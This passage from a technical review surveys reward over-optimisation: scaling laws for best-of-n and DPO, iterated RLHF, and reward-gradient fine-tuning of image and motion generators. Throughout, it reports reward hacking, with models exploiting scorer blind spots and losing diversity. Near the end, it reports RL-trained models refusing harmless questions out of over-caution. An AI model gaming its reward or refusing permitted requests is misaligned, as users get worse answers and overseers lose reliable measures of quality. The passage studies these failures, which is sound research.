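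The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so no strategy can do better than picking the best of these. The highest of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed either limit, so the formula takes the minimum of the two.

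To show that a model can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives the set's full ranking. For each prompt, the model takes a random group of at most e^K relevant responses from the set and picks the highest-ranked. When K and the amount of data are large, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The same law holds for noisy labels.

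The data limit depends on the number of comparisons, M, only through a logarithm, so extra data raises it slowly. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the limit is 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by 12%, to 4.69σ.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. The rule is less useful for choosing the first budget, because p is stylised and a developer would struggle to measure it.

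They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noise-free labels, the √(log M) curve explained at least 97.0% of the variation for every proxy size. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it explained around 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies.

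The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, at 99.0%, although the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The team also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from variety rather than quantity. They measured the height of the peak but didn't test whether the advice about K works. They also didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they only reweighted answers the base model had already produced.

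The formula also levels off without falling, so it explains why gains run out but not why the gold score declines. In the proof, the proxy gives an average score to any response it has no information about, but a real proxy may give such a response a very high score.

The theorem suggests a reason to worry about rare prompts. Aouad and colleagues use the same p for every prompt. If a rare type had a p of 0.01% instead of 1%, its data limit with 300,000 comparisons would be 2.87σ, and the matching KL budget would be about 4.1 instead of 8.7. A budget that suits common prompts would be about twice as large as the data on the rare type can support. This extrapolates from the theorem, and their experiments don't test it.

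### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the base model, than the rejected one. DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might hope that it avoids over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward model, GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

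Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these results which of the two formulas is right.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, over-optimised much less. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and an implicit reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model. This result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the optimised model hardly matters.

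Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model that gives each of them a probability of 50% achieves this, but so does a model that nearly always produces C, which nobody has rated, and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

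### Repeating the cycle

If over-optimisation comes from outputs that the proxy has never seen, one remedy is to collect labels on those outputs and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. Covering the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh proxy for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Two rounds would add 0.69βd, three 1.10βd and four 1.39βd, so each extra round would help less.

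Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxies. In each round, the latest policy generated new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new proxy and optimised against it. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, as long as the team restarted from the base model each time. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

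Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting from the base model worked best. Training each proxy on only the newest comparisons also helped a lot, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more data.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once a policy had over-optimised, training on later proxies didn't correct it, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes this kind of continuation, but with steps short enough to add up to the same total distance. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round, which took the policy well past the peak, so their result is stronger evidence that overshooting is harmful than that the formula is wrong.

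### What the design can and cannot establish

The main strength of these simulations is that they isolate the cause of a fall in true reward. The gold model stays fixed and defines what counts as good, so if the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the two models must rate the new outputs differently. With human raters, a similar fall could come from a change in the raters or from noise in a small sample.

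The main weakness is that the gold model is itself a learned reward. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies from the same family of language models, and they note that correlation between reward models might keep the results from applying to real settings. If the gold model and a proxy share errors, an output that exploits one of them will score high on both, and the simulation will understate the damage. The design also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

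A simulation can avoid learned models by drawing the true reward from a known distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) did this for best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normally distributed, the true reward kept rising, as the noise formula in the theory section predicts. But such a simulation can't show what kind of errors real scorers make.

None of these experiments back-propagates a reward through a generator. We should expect direct reward fine-tuning to over-optimise too, but the fitted values of α and β are of little use for predicting when this will happen.

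#### Averages over prompts

Every curve so far is an average over prompts, and even a single model's average score can mislead. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that in every round the mismatch between them grew again at high KL divergence, which the average scores did not show.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and the pattern can differ between prompts.

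In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, suppose that 90% of the prompts are easy, with α = 1.1, and 10% are hard, with α = 0.1, while β is the same for both. The average over all prompts is still exactly the original curve. At its peak, with about 1,400 samples, the average gain is 1.25, but easy prompts gain 1.5 and hard ones lose 1.0. For the hard prompts, even best-of-3 is slightly worse than a single sample. We therefore can't infer from a perfect fit to the average whether hard prompts improved.

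No published gold-model study seems to split its results by prompt difficulty. The closest evidence comes from maths questions, whose answers researchers can check without a gold model.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) sorted 500 questions into five levels by how often the base model solved them. It compared best-of-n with beam search, a stronger optimiser that uses a learned reward to choose the most promising partial solutions at each step. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as it used more samples, which suggests over-optimisation. On the next two levels, it consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

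The clearest damage was on easy questions, though one might have feared it would be on hard ones. This may be partly because accuracy on easy questions starts higher and so can fall further. If the base model solves a question 2% of the time, its accuracy on that question can hardly fall, however bad the scorer is. A finer measure of quality might still show answers to hard questions getting worse.

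Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a similar pattern. With 32 samples per question, choosing the answer with the highest learned reward was less accurate than a majority vote on easy questions and more accurate on hard ones. The comparison itself makes this pattern likely, because a majority vote is almost always right when most samples are correct and usually wrong when most are incorrect. This leaves little room for the learned reward to do better on easy questions or worse on hard ones. It is more telling that the highest-scoring answer changed from correct to incorrect more often as the number of samples grew. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer was one the model rarely gave, as one would expect if the scorer fails on unfamiliar outputs.

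Evidence from programming points the other way. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models keep trying until their code passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a much larger set. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and their passing solutions were more likely to be wrong. When wrong solutions were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The study scored solutions with tests rather than a learned reward. Its results may also differ from the maths results because it counted a wrong program as worse than no program, whereas replacing one wrong maths answer with another does not change the score.

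Difficulty also matters when choosing training prompts. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked prompts by difficulty, measured by the average learned reward of a model's answers, and trained the model with DPO on different subsets. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest quarter raised its win rate on a standard benchmark from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%. For a stronger model of the same size, the gap almost disappeared. Dropping the hardest quarter from the full training set slightly improved the benchmark result for both of the weaker models tested, so a developer who looks only at the average has a reason to leave hard prompts out. The paper does not report how the models then performed on hard prompts.

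## Experiments that back-propagate a reward through the generator

Researchers who back-propagate a reward through a generator usually have no gold model, so they judge true quality by looking at pictures, asking people, or applying a second scorer.

### One update, step by step

Clark and colleagues applied DRaFT to Stable Diffusion 1.4. This model denoises a latent, which is a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. An update starts with a prompt and a latent of pure noise. At each of 50 steps, counting down from 50 to 1, the network predicts the noise ε in the current latent x_t. The sampler uses that prediction to estimate the clean latent, then computes a slightly less noisy one:

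clean estimate = (x_t − σ_t × ε) / α_t

x_(t−1) = α_(t−1) × clean estimate + σ_(t−1) × ε

Here α_t and σ_t set how much image and how much noise the latent contains at step t.

The decoder then produces the image and the reward model scores it. Back-propagation runs from the score through the decoder and the denoising steps, and the optimiser updates only the LoRA weights.

Storing every intermediate value from 50 passes through the network would take too much memory. Clark and colleagues stored only the latent at the start of each step and recomputed the rest during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. Their small runs used 2,000 updates with four images each and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips.

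### Where each method cuts the gradient

The weights affect the image at all 50 steps, so the full gradient is a sum of 50 terms. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) show that each term contains the slope of the score, the product of the derivatives of all later steps, and the direct effect of the weights at that step. If every later step stretches a small change by 10%, the first step's term grows by a factor of 1.1^49, or about 107, because 49 steps follow it. If every later step shrinks the change by 10%, the factor is about 0.006. In a real network, each step stretches some directions and shrinks others, but the effects compound in the same way.

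The main methods differ in how much of this chain they keep. The table uses Clark and colleagues' settings.

| Method | Image that the reward model scores | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | A one-step prediction of the final image, made at a random step among the last 20 | That step only |
| DRaFT | The finished image | All 50 |
| DRaFT-K | The finished image | The last K |
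| DRaFT-LV | The finished image, plus two copies with a little noise added and removed again | The last step, once for each copy |

Xu and colleagues published ReFL, the first of these methods, in 2023. The LV in DRaFT-LV stands for "low variance", because averaging over several copies makes the gradient less noisy. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues published in 2023, also back-propagates a reward through a truncated chain.

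Back-propagating through only part of the chain saves memory and also works better. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient exploded as it passed through more steps, and that clipping long gradients only partly helped. They used the preference scorer HPSv2 as the reward. The average score was 0.270 for the base model, 0.303 after training with the full chain, 0.343 with the last ten steps, 0.347 with the last step alone, and 0.354 with DRaFT-LV. Dou and colleagues also keep only one step's calculations for the backward pass, which cut computation by about 90% and often gave better results than full back-propagation.

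Long chains caused the opposite problem in human motion generation. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that the product of derivatives shrank towards zero in a 50-step model, so the early steps got almost no training. Shortening the chain helped here too, with DRaFT-10 matching motions to their descriptions better than DRaFT-50.

A truncated gradient can point in a very different direction from the full one. Clark and colleagues found that for K above 30, the DRaFT-K gradient was nearly at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. As shown in the theory section, a small enough step along the full gradient of J can't lower the average reward, but this isn't guaranteed for a truncated gradient, even though truncation raised the average faster in practice.

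Back-propagating through only the last step also changes the earlier steps, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained adapter for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed. It had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference. Training on the final step can therefore alter an image's composition, which forms in the early steps.

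### Fast gains, then collapse

In a small 2023 test, DRaFT was 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and the reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10. The images improved at first, but with more training the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

The choice of reward probably made this collapse more likely. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a single image can get the highest score for all 45 prompts. HPSv2 and PickScore do use the prompt, so drawing the same thing for every prompt should lower the score.

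Diversity still falls with these scorers, though less completely. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. As the score rose, faces came to look alike across prompts and spots of light kept appearing in the background.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to prevent collapse. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the images collapsed even with 95% of it switched off. They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. The images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and some looked overly stylised.

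ImageReFL uses the tuned model only for the last steps of generation. For the larger model, SDXL, the base model runs the first 35 of 40 steps, which largely settle composition and pose, and the tuned model runs the last five. In training, ImageReFL adds noise to a real photograph, has the model remove it, and back-propagates the reward score of the result. It also uses the ordinary denoising loss, and every fourth update is a standard ReFL update.

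The table compares ReFL and ImageReFL on SDXL, with HPSv2.1 as the training reward. Higher scores are better except for FID, which measures distance from real images.

| Measure | ReFL | ImageReFL |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 39.31 | 37.00 |
| PickScore | 22.96 | 23.54 |
| ImageReward | 1.475 | 1.519 |
| MPS, another preference scorer | 16.36 | 16.32 |
| Diversity among images for one prompt | 0.153 | 0.212 |
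| FID | 45.3 | 31.7 |

ReFL's clear lead on the training reward disappears on the other three scorers, and people's judgments mostly agreed with those scorers. In a study with 20 participants, ImageReFL's images won 72% of the comparisons for attractiveness and 71% for faithfulness to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same reward, they won only 46% for attractiveness.

Sorokin and colleagues don't include the base models in this comparison, so it shows that ImageReFL over-optimised less than ReFL but not whether either method improved on the base models.

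Loss of diversity matters especially for hard prompts. If the base model gets a prompt right one time in ten, a user who generates ten images will often find a good one. A tuned model that makes nearly the same image every time will get that prompt right almost always or almost never. Average diversity scores don't show which happened on a given prompt.

### How gradients find a scorer's blind spots

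In one experiment, Clark and colleagues used a reward with an obvious error. They replaced the preference scorer with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and rewarded the generator when the classifier labelled its pictures "cat", even though the prompts still asked for other animals, such as a mouse, a bear or a dog.

The generator could earn this reward by drawing a cat, but after tuning it mostly kept the shape of the requested animal and gave it cat-like texture. Earlier research had shown that classifiers of this kind rely more on texture than on shape. The gradient of the "cat" score alone was therefore enough to lead the generator to a known weakness.

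The generator's earlier training may also have played a part. It had learned to draw a mouse when the prompt contains "mouse", and altering the fur takes a smaller change to the model than altering the whole animal. As with any reward fine-tuning, the result reflects both what the classifier rewards and what the generator can easily change.

This kind of mistake is harder to notice with a preference scorer, because extra contrast or detail may look like an improvement for a long time, whereas fur on a mouse looks wrong at once. Clark and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, as the reward for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score kept rising, but the image quality got worse after many steps.

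### Two prompts with opposite results

Clark and colleagues also trained a larger DRaFT-LV model on a different reward, a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. Given the same raccoon prompt, the base model drew a raccoon washing dishes less than half the time, and the tuned model did so almost always. But the tuned model also added detail to images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

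These two observations don't fit the pattern of easy cases improving while hard ones get worse. The raccoon prompt was fairly hard for the base model, yet its results improved. Simple drawings got worse, although they were presumably easier for the base model; Clark and colleagues give no success rate for them.

The scorer's ability to tell correct images from incorrect ones may explain the results better than prompt difficulty does. PickScore and HPSv2 measure how well a picture matches its prompt, and a raccoon at a sink looks very different from a raccoon in a forest. The base model could also already draw the scene correctly some of the time. A prompt for four cups to the left of a kettle might not benefit in the same way, because PickScore is close to chance on spatial relations.

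The unwanted detail has two possible explanations, which correspond to the two terms in the first-order formula. The scorers may give detailed pictures higher scores even when the prompt asks for simplicity, in which case the reward is inaccurate on those prompts. Or the reward may be accurate there, but training on thousands of other prompts may have taught the model to add detail everywhere, which would be interference. Checking whether the learned reward rose or fell on the simple prompts would help distinguish the two. Clark and colleagues describe the problem as overgeneralising the reward, but show only example pictures.

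### Human motion

Tan and colleagues applied reward gradients to models that generate human motion from text. Their method, EasyTune, updates the weights after every denoising step and cuts the gradient between steps, so the gradient cannot explode or vanish along the chain. The reward comes from a retrieval model that measures how well a motion matches a description. They improved the retrieval model by training it on its own mistakes, without human ratings.

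On a standard motion dataset, a separate test measured how often a motion's own description ranked first. The rate rose from 48.1% for the base model to 58.1% after fine-tuning. FID fell from 0.473 to 0.132, so the motions also became more realistic on average. Real recordings score only 51.1% on the description test. A generated motion can hardly be more faithful to a description than a real recording of the described action, so part of the gain may come from motions that exaggerate the action.

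In one of the team's failure cases, the prompt describes a person standing up, lifting the right foot and putting it down again, but the over-optimised model lifts the foot repeatedly. In another, the prompt describes a squat followed by a walk forward, and the model combines them into a squatting walk. Both motions contain the right actions, but in the wrong number or order.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Tan and colleagues say that their method is free of reward hacking, meaning that it doesn't exploit errors in the reward. This can be consistent with the failures they report if the claim applies to a model stopped earlier, because those failures appear when training continues after the model has converged. Their evidence for the claim is a study in which five people rated each motion for the first 100 prompts in the test set and preferred the tuned model overall. The appendix describes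 that model as a variant with a KL penalty. The model could still have failed on some prompts despite being preferred overall.

They also checked whether the reward model could recognise realistic movement. Given no description, it scored the real motion above a generated one in 48 of 50 pairs. However, the generated motions came from the base model. A reward model that can detect the base model's flaws may still give high scores to motions with the new flaws that appear when a generator is trained against it.

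### Video, medicine and molecules

Reward gradients are also used for video, where *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists VADER and T2V-Turbo among the methods. In medical imaging, *CRAFT* (2026) back-propagates the score of a vision-language model through the last K denoising steps. It adds a second reward for similarity to a real medical image, to discourage exaggerated signs of disease. An exaggerated tumour might be easy for a scorer to recognise but useless for training a doctor or a diagnostic model. *Optimizing 3D Diffusion Models for Medical Imaging via Multi-Scale Reward Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about reinforcement learning on brain scans, where a model might invent features that the scorer rates as realistic but that have no clinical validity.

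Work on molecules offers less direct evidence. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) uses distillation to tune a protein generator. Its rewards include a structure predictor's confidence in its predictions. This confidence is a learned reward, and a protein can score highly on it without working in a laboratory.

In *Geometric Relevance Is Not Sufficient*, Brown, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues (2026) continued training DiffDock, a docking model that predicts how a small molecule sits in a protein, on example poses without a learned reward. The tuned model's top-ranked pose was correct more often than the starting model's, but the share of cases with at least one correct pose among ten samples was the same. Hard cases, in which none of the ten poses is correct, were therefore as common as before, though they may not have involved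 the same molecules.

### What the averages can show

In Clark and colleagues' results, DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2 raised the mean HPSv2 score over the base model's by 0.083 for animation prompts, 0.089 for concept art, 0.089 for paintings and 0.075 for photos. None of the four categories got worse on average by this measure.

The measure is also the training reward, which makes the gains hard to interpret. SDXL, a newer and larger model, scores only about 0.008 above Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same test, while the fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.084 above the original. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have improved the pictures ten times as much as a new generation of model did, so the scorer is probably rating images outside the range where its scores mean much.

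Clark and colleagues ran two tests of how well the gains transfer. When they trained on HPSv2 with a different set of prompts, the model kept about 78% of the gain. When they trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 gain was about 21% as large. Photos gained the least of any category in the first test and the most in the second. We would expect a smaller gain on a score that the model didn't train on, so over-optimisation doesn't explain all of the missing 79%. But the learned style clearly carries over to new prompts more easily than to a different reward model.

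The four categories are image styles, and each contains both easy and hard prompts, so a category's average could rise while its hard prompts got worse. Sorokin and colleagues average over 400 prompts with five images each, and Tan and colleagues average over a test set, so their main results have the same limitation.

A single score per image can also hide local damage. *DiffDoctor* (2025) criticises DRaFT and AlignProp for raising an overall score while ignoring pixel-level detail, and proposes a model that locates flaws in the image. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) reports artifacts and repeated background objects in images from leading reward-tuned generators, despite good metrics.

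### Does gradient access make over-optimisation worse, or only faster?

Generators trained with reinforcement learning also exploit their scorers. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes repeated cases in image models, along with severe losses of diversity. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately measured how free the images were of artifacts, and none of the existing rewards it tested improved this meaningfully during training.

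Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, also tuned a small image generator without using the reward's gradient. FID rose from 2.9 to 55.9 when they rewarded images that are hard to compress, and to 161.9 when they rewarded images that are easy to compress. Not all of this increase is damage, because a generator that succeeds at making very simple images will differ from ordinary photographs, and that difference raises FID.

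*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect similar results from back-propagation and reinforcement learning. It shows that ReFL, DRaFT and common reinforcement learning methods can all be written as training towards the same kind of target, which is the base model's denoising direction plus a correction towards higher reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the correction and how strongly they apply it at each step.

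According to Lee and colleagues, gradient-based estimates vary little from sample to sample but are badly biased at the noisiest steps. One reason is that many of these methods score a one-step guess at the final image. When the latent is mostly noise, the best guess is a blurred average of many possible images, and the reward's gradient on a blurred image can be misleading. Estimates that use only the reward's value are unbiased, but they vary more towards the end of denoising. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but bias pushes in the same direction each time, so gradient methods, though faster, could give worse results.

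*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that the root cause of reward hacking is back-propagating the reward indiscriminately through all the denoising steps. This can't be the whole explanation, since methods that never back-propagate a reward have the same problem, but back-propagating this way could still make it worse.

How a method computes the gradient seems to matter. In Tan and colleagues' motion experiments, AlignProp and DRaFT-10 scored almost the same on the description test (56.0% and 56.5%), but AlignProp's motions were noticeably further from real ones, with an FID of 0.266 compared with 0.195 for DRaFT-10. EasyTune did better than both on both measures. It also trained fastest, reaching one reward level 7.3 times sooner than DRaFT, so faster optimisation doesn't necessarily lower quality.

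A fair test of gradient access would compare gradient-based and reinforcement learning runs at the same level of learned reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty in this way. The penalty slowed training, but runs that reached similar rewards exploited the reward in similar ways. The *ReDiF* comparison described earlier can't isolate the effect of gradient access, because its runs also differed in other ways.

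The evidence that gradients make over-optimisation faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make it worse at a given reward. Speed alone is a practical problem, because if a run reaches its best version 200 times sooner, a developer who saves and checks the model at intervals suited to reinforcement learning may miss it.

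## Case-by-case comparisons before and after training

To see which cases a new model fixed and which it broke, a developer can run the old and new models on the same cases and compare the results one by one. An average can't show this. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual way of counting the changes, using image classifiers.

### Counting flips

Suppose the old model gets 700 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 750 right. One possible breakdown is:

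| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 190 |

The 60 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the 110 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. The number of correct cases rises by 110 − 60 = 50, which raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 6%.

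The two accuracies determine only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. With the same totals, there could be anywhere from 0 to 250 negative flips. With 250, the new model would fix all 300 of the old model's failures but break more than a third of its successes.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 60/700, or 8.6%. Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. Here the expected rate is 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5% of cases, so the relative rate is 6/17.5, or 34%.

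Some flips happen even when nothing has gone wrong. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it should cause fewer of these flips, but some negative flips don't prove that the reward was at fault.

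A generative predictor also produces flips through sampling alone. If it gets a case right half the time, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that one sample before training is right and one after is wrong, which counts as a negative flip even if training changed nothing. A developer can take many samples per case and compare success rates, or compare two sets of samples from the base model to see how many flips occur by chance.

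### Flips across model updates

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips between a language model and its successor. They fine-tuned both models on the same task with LoRA and compared their answers. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

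| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flip rate | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that negative flips are more common when an update brings a smaller gain. The negative flip rates fit this, but the last column doesn't. Phi 1.5 had the largest gain and the lowest flip rate, yet it failed 59% of the problems that Phi 1 could solve. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of all problems, so the flip rate could not have been higher than that. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky, so the 59% may overstate the loss of real ability.

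Average accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong and slightly more changed from wrong to right.

Echterhoff and colleagues then trained an adapter to reduce the flips. The adapted model learns to match the new model on tokens it predicts correctly, and the old model on the rest. The adapter cut the HellaSwag flip rate for Llama by about 40%, to 6.1%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the old model was weak. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on maths, it removed only 2% of the flips and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

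Summaries, like images, are rarely just right or wrong, so the team counted any drop in a summary's ROUGE-1 score as a negative flip. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary. After the Llama update, the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. This count treats small and large drops alike, so the team also measured the average size of the gains and losses. Anyone comparing image scores before and after fine-tuning would need to do the same.

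More recent work on image classifiers also finds that average accuracy can improve while some individual cases get worse. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) updated a classifier to recognise additional categories, using a method meant to preserve its accuracy on the original ones. On ImageNet, the error rate for the original categories fell from 25.6% to 24.7%, but 6.1% of images in those categories still flipped from right to wrong, compared with 9.2% without the method.

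None of these updates involved a learned reward. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied flips caused by preference training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a learned reward. On a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4 Turbo gave the trained model a win rate of 56.0% but judged its answer worse than the earlier model's for 24.1% of prompts. On a summarisation dataset the average got worse too, with a win rate of 18.6% and worse answers for 38.2% of prompts.

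One example is the question "What are the toughest questions in the world?" The earlier model answered with a list, while the trained model apologised that it couldn't provide an exhaustive one. The question was easy, but the trained model had become too cautious to answer it.

### Why flips say little about hard cases

A case can be a negative flip only if the old model got it right, so hard cases, which the old model mostly got wrong, barely affect the flip rate. Suppose a test has 900 easy cases, of which the old model gets 90% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 10% right. If the new model fails every hard case the old one solved, that adds 10 flips. If it also fails one in twenty of the easy cases the old one solved, that adds about 40. The overall flip rate is then about 5%, and four fifths of the flips are easy cases, even though the new model can no longer solve any of the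 hard ones.

The table also doesn't show changes within the bottom-right cell. If the old model drew five cups instead of four and the new one draws a blur, both outputs count as wrong. To see this damage, a developer needs a graded score for each case, and should report the easy and hard cases separately.

A milder version of the idea is that flips happen on borderline cases, which the old model got right with little confidence. Sheng and Lu tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including five updates within the same model family. They measured how well the old model's uncertainty separated flips from other cases using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen non-flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the results ranged from 0.44 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark and the update. The link was weaker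 on harder tasks. Random sampling doesn't explain these flips, because the models always chose the most likely next token.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether flips happen where the update changed the model most. Measures of change, including KL divergence, often improved predictions of flips on harder maths and programming tasks, but no measure worked best for every update. The size of the shift on a single input is therefore not a reliable indicator of whether the update caused damage there.

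### Separating new failures from old ones

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a model's failures come from training on a flawed reward. They studied models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The main task was to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers used a 235-billion-parameter model to compare the answers before and after reinforcement learning and classify some of them as reward hacking.

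They report two rates:

reward hacking rate = share of all the trained model's answers that are hacks

newly rewarded failure rate = share of hacks among answers that earn a higher reward than the earlier model's answer to the same question

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are hacks, an overall rate of 40%. If 500 of the answers earned a higher reward than before training and 250 of those are hacks, the rate among them is 50%, compared with 30% among the other 500. Yao and colleagues found that the rate among answers whose reward rose exceeded the overall rate in several settings, and they conclude that training actively creates failures.

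That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the second rate doesn't require the earlier answer to have been acceptable. If the earlier model refused a harmless question and the trained model refuses it in a format that scores higher, the case counts as a newly rewarded failure even though the earlier model also failed. A stricter count would include only cases where the earlier answer was acceptable, the new one is a hack, and the reward rose. Such cases would also point to an error in the reward rather than interference.

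For a more direct comparison of answer quality, the judge scored both answers to each question from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for a reward that checked answers for keywords from a reference answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Average change in quality | Share of answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | +0.01 | 41.7% |
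| 32 billion | +0.22 | 26.4% |

At every size, the average score rose, but at least a quarter of the answers got worse. Part of this decline is noise, since two answers from an unchanged model would also get different scores. Comparing two sets of answers from the earlier model would show how much.

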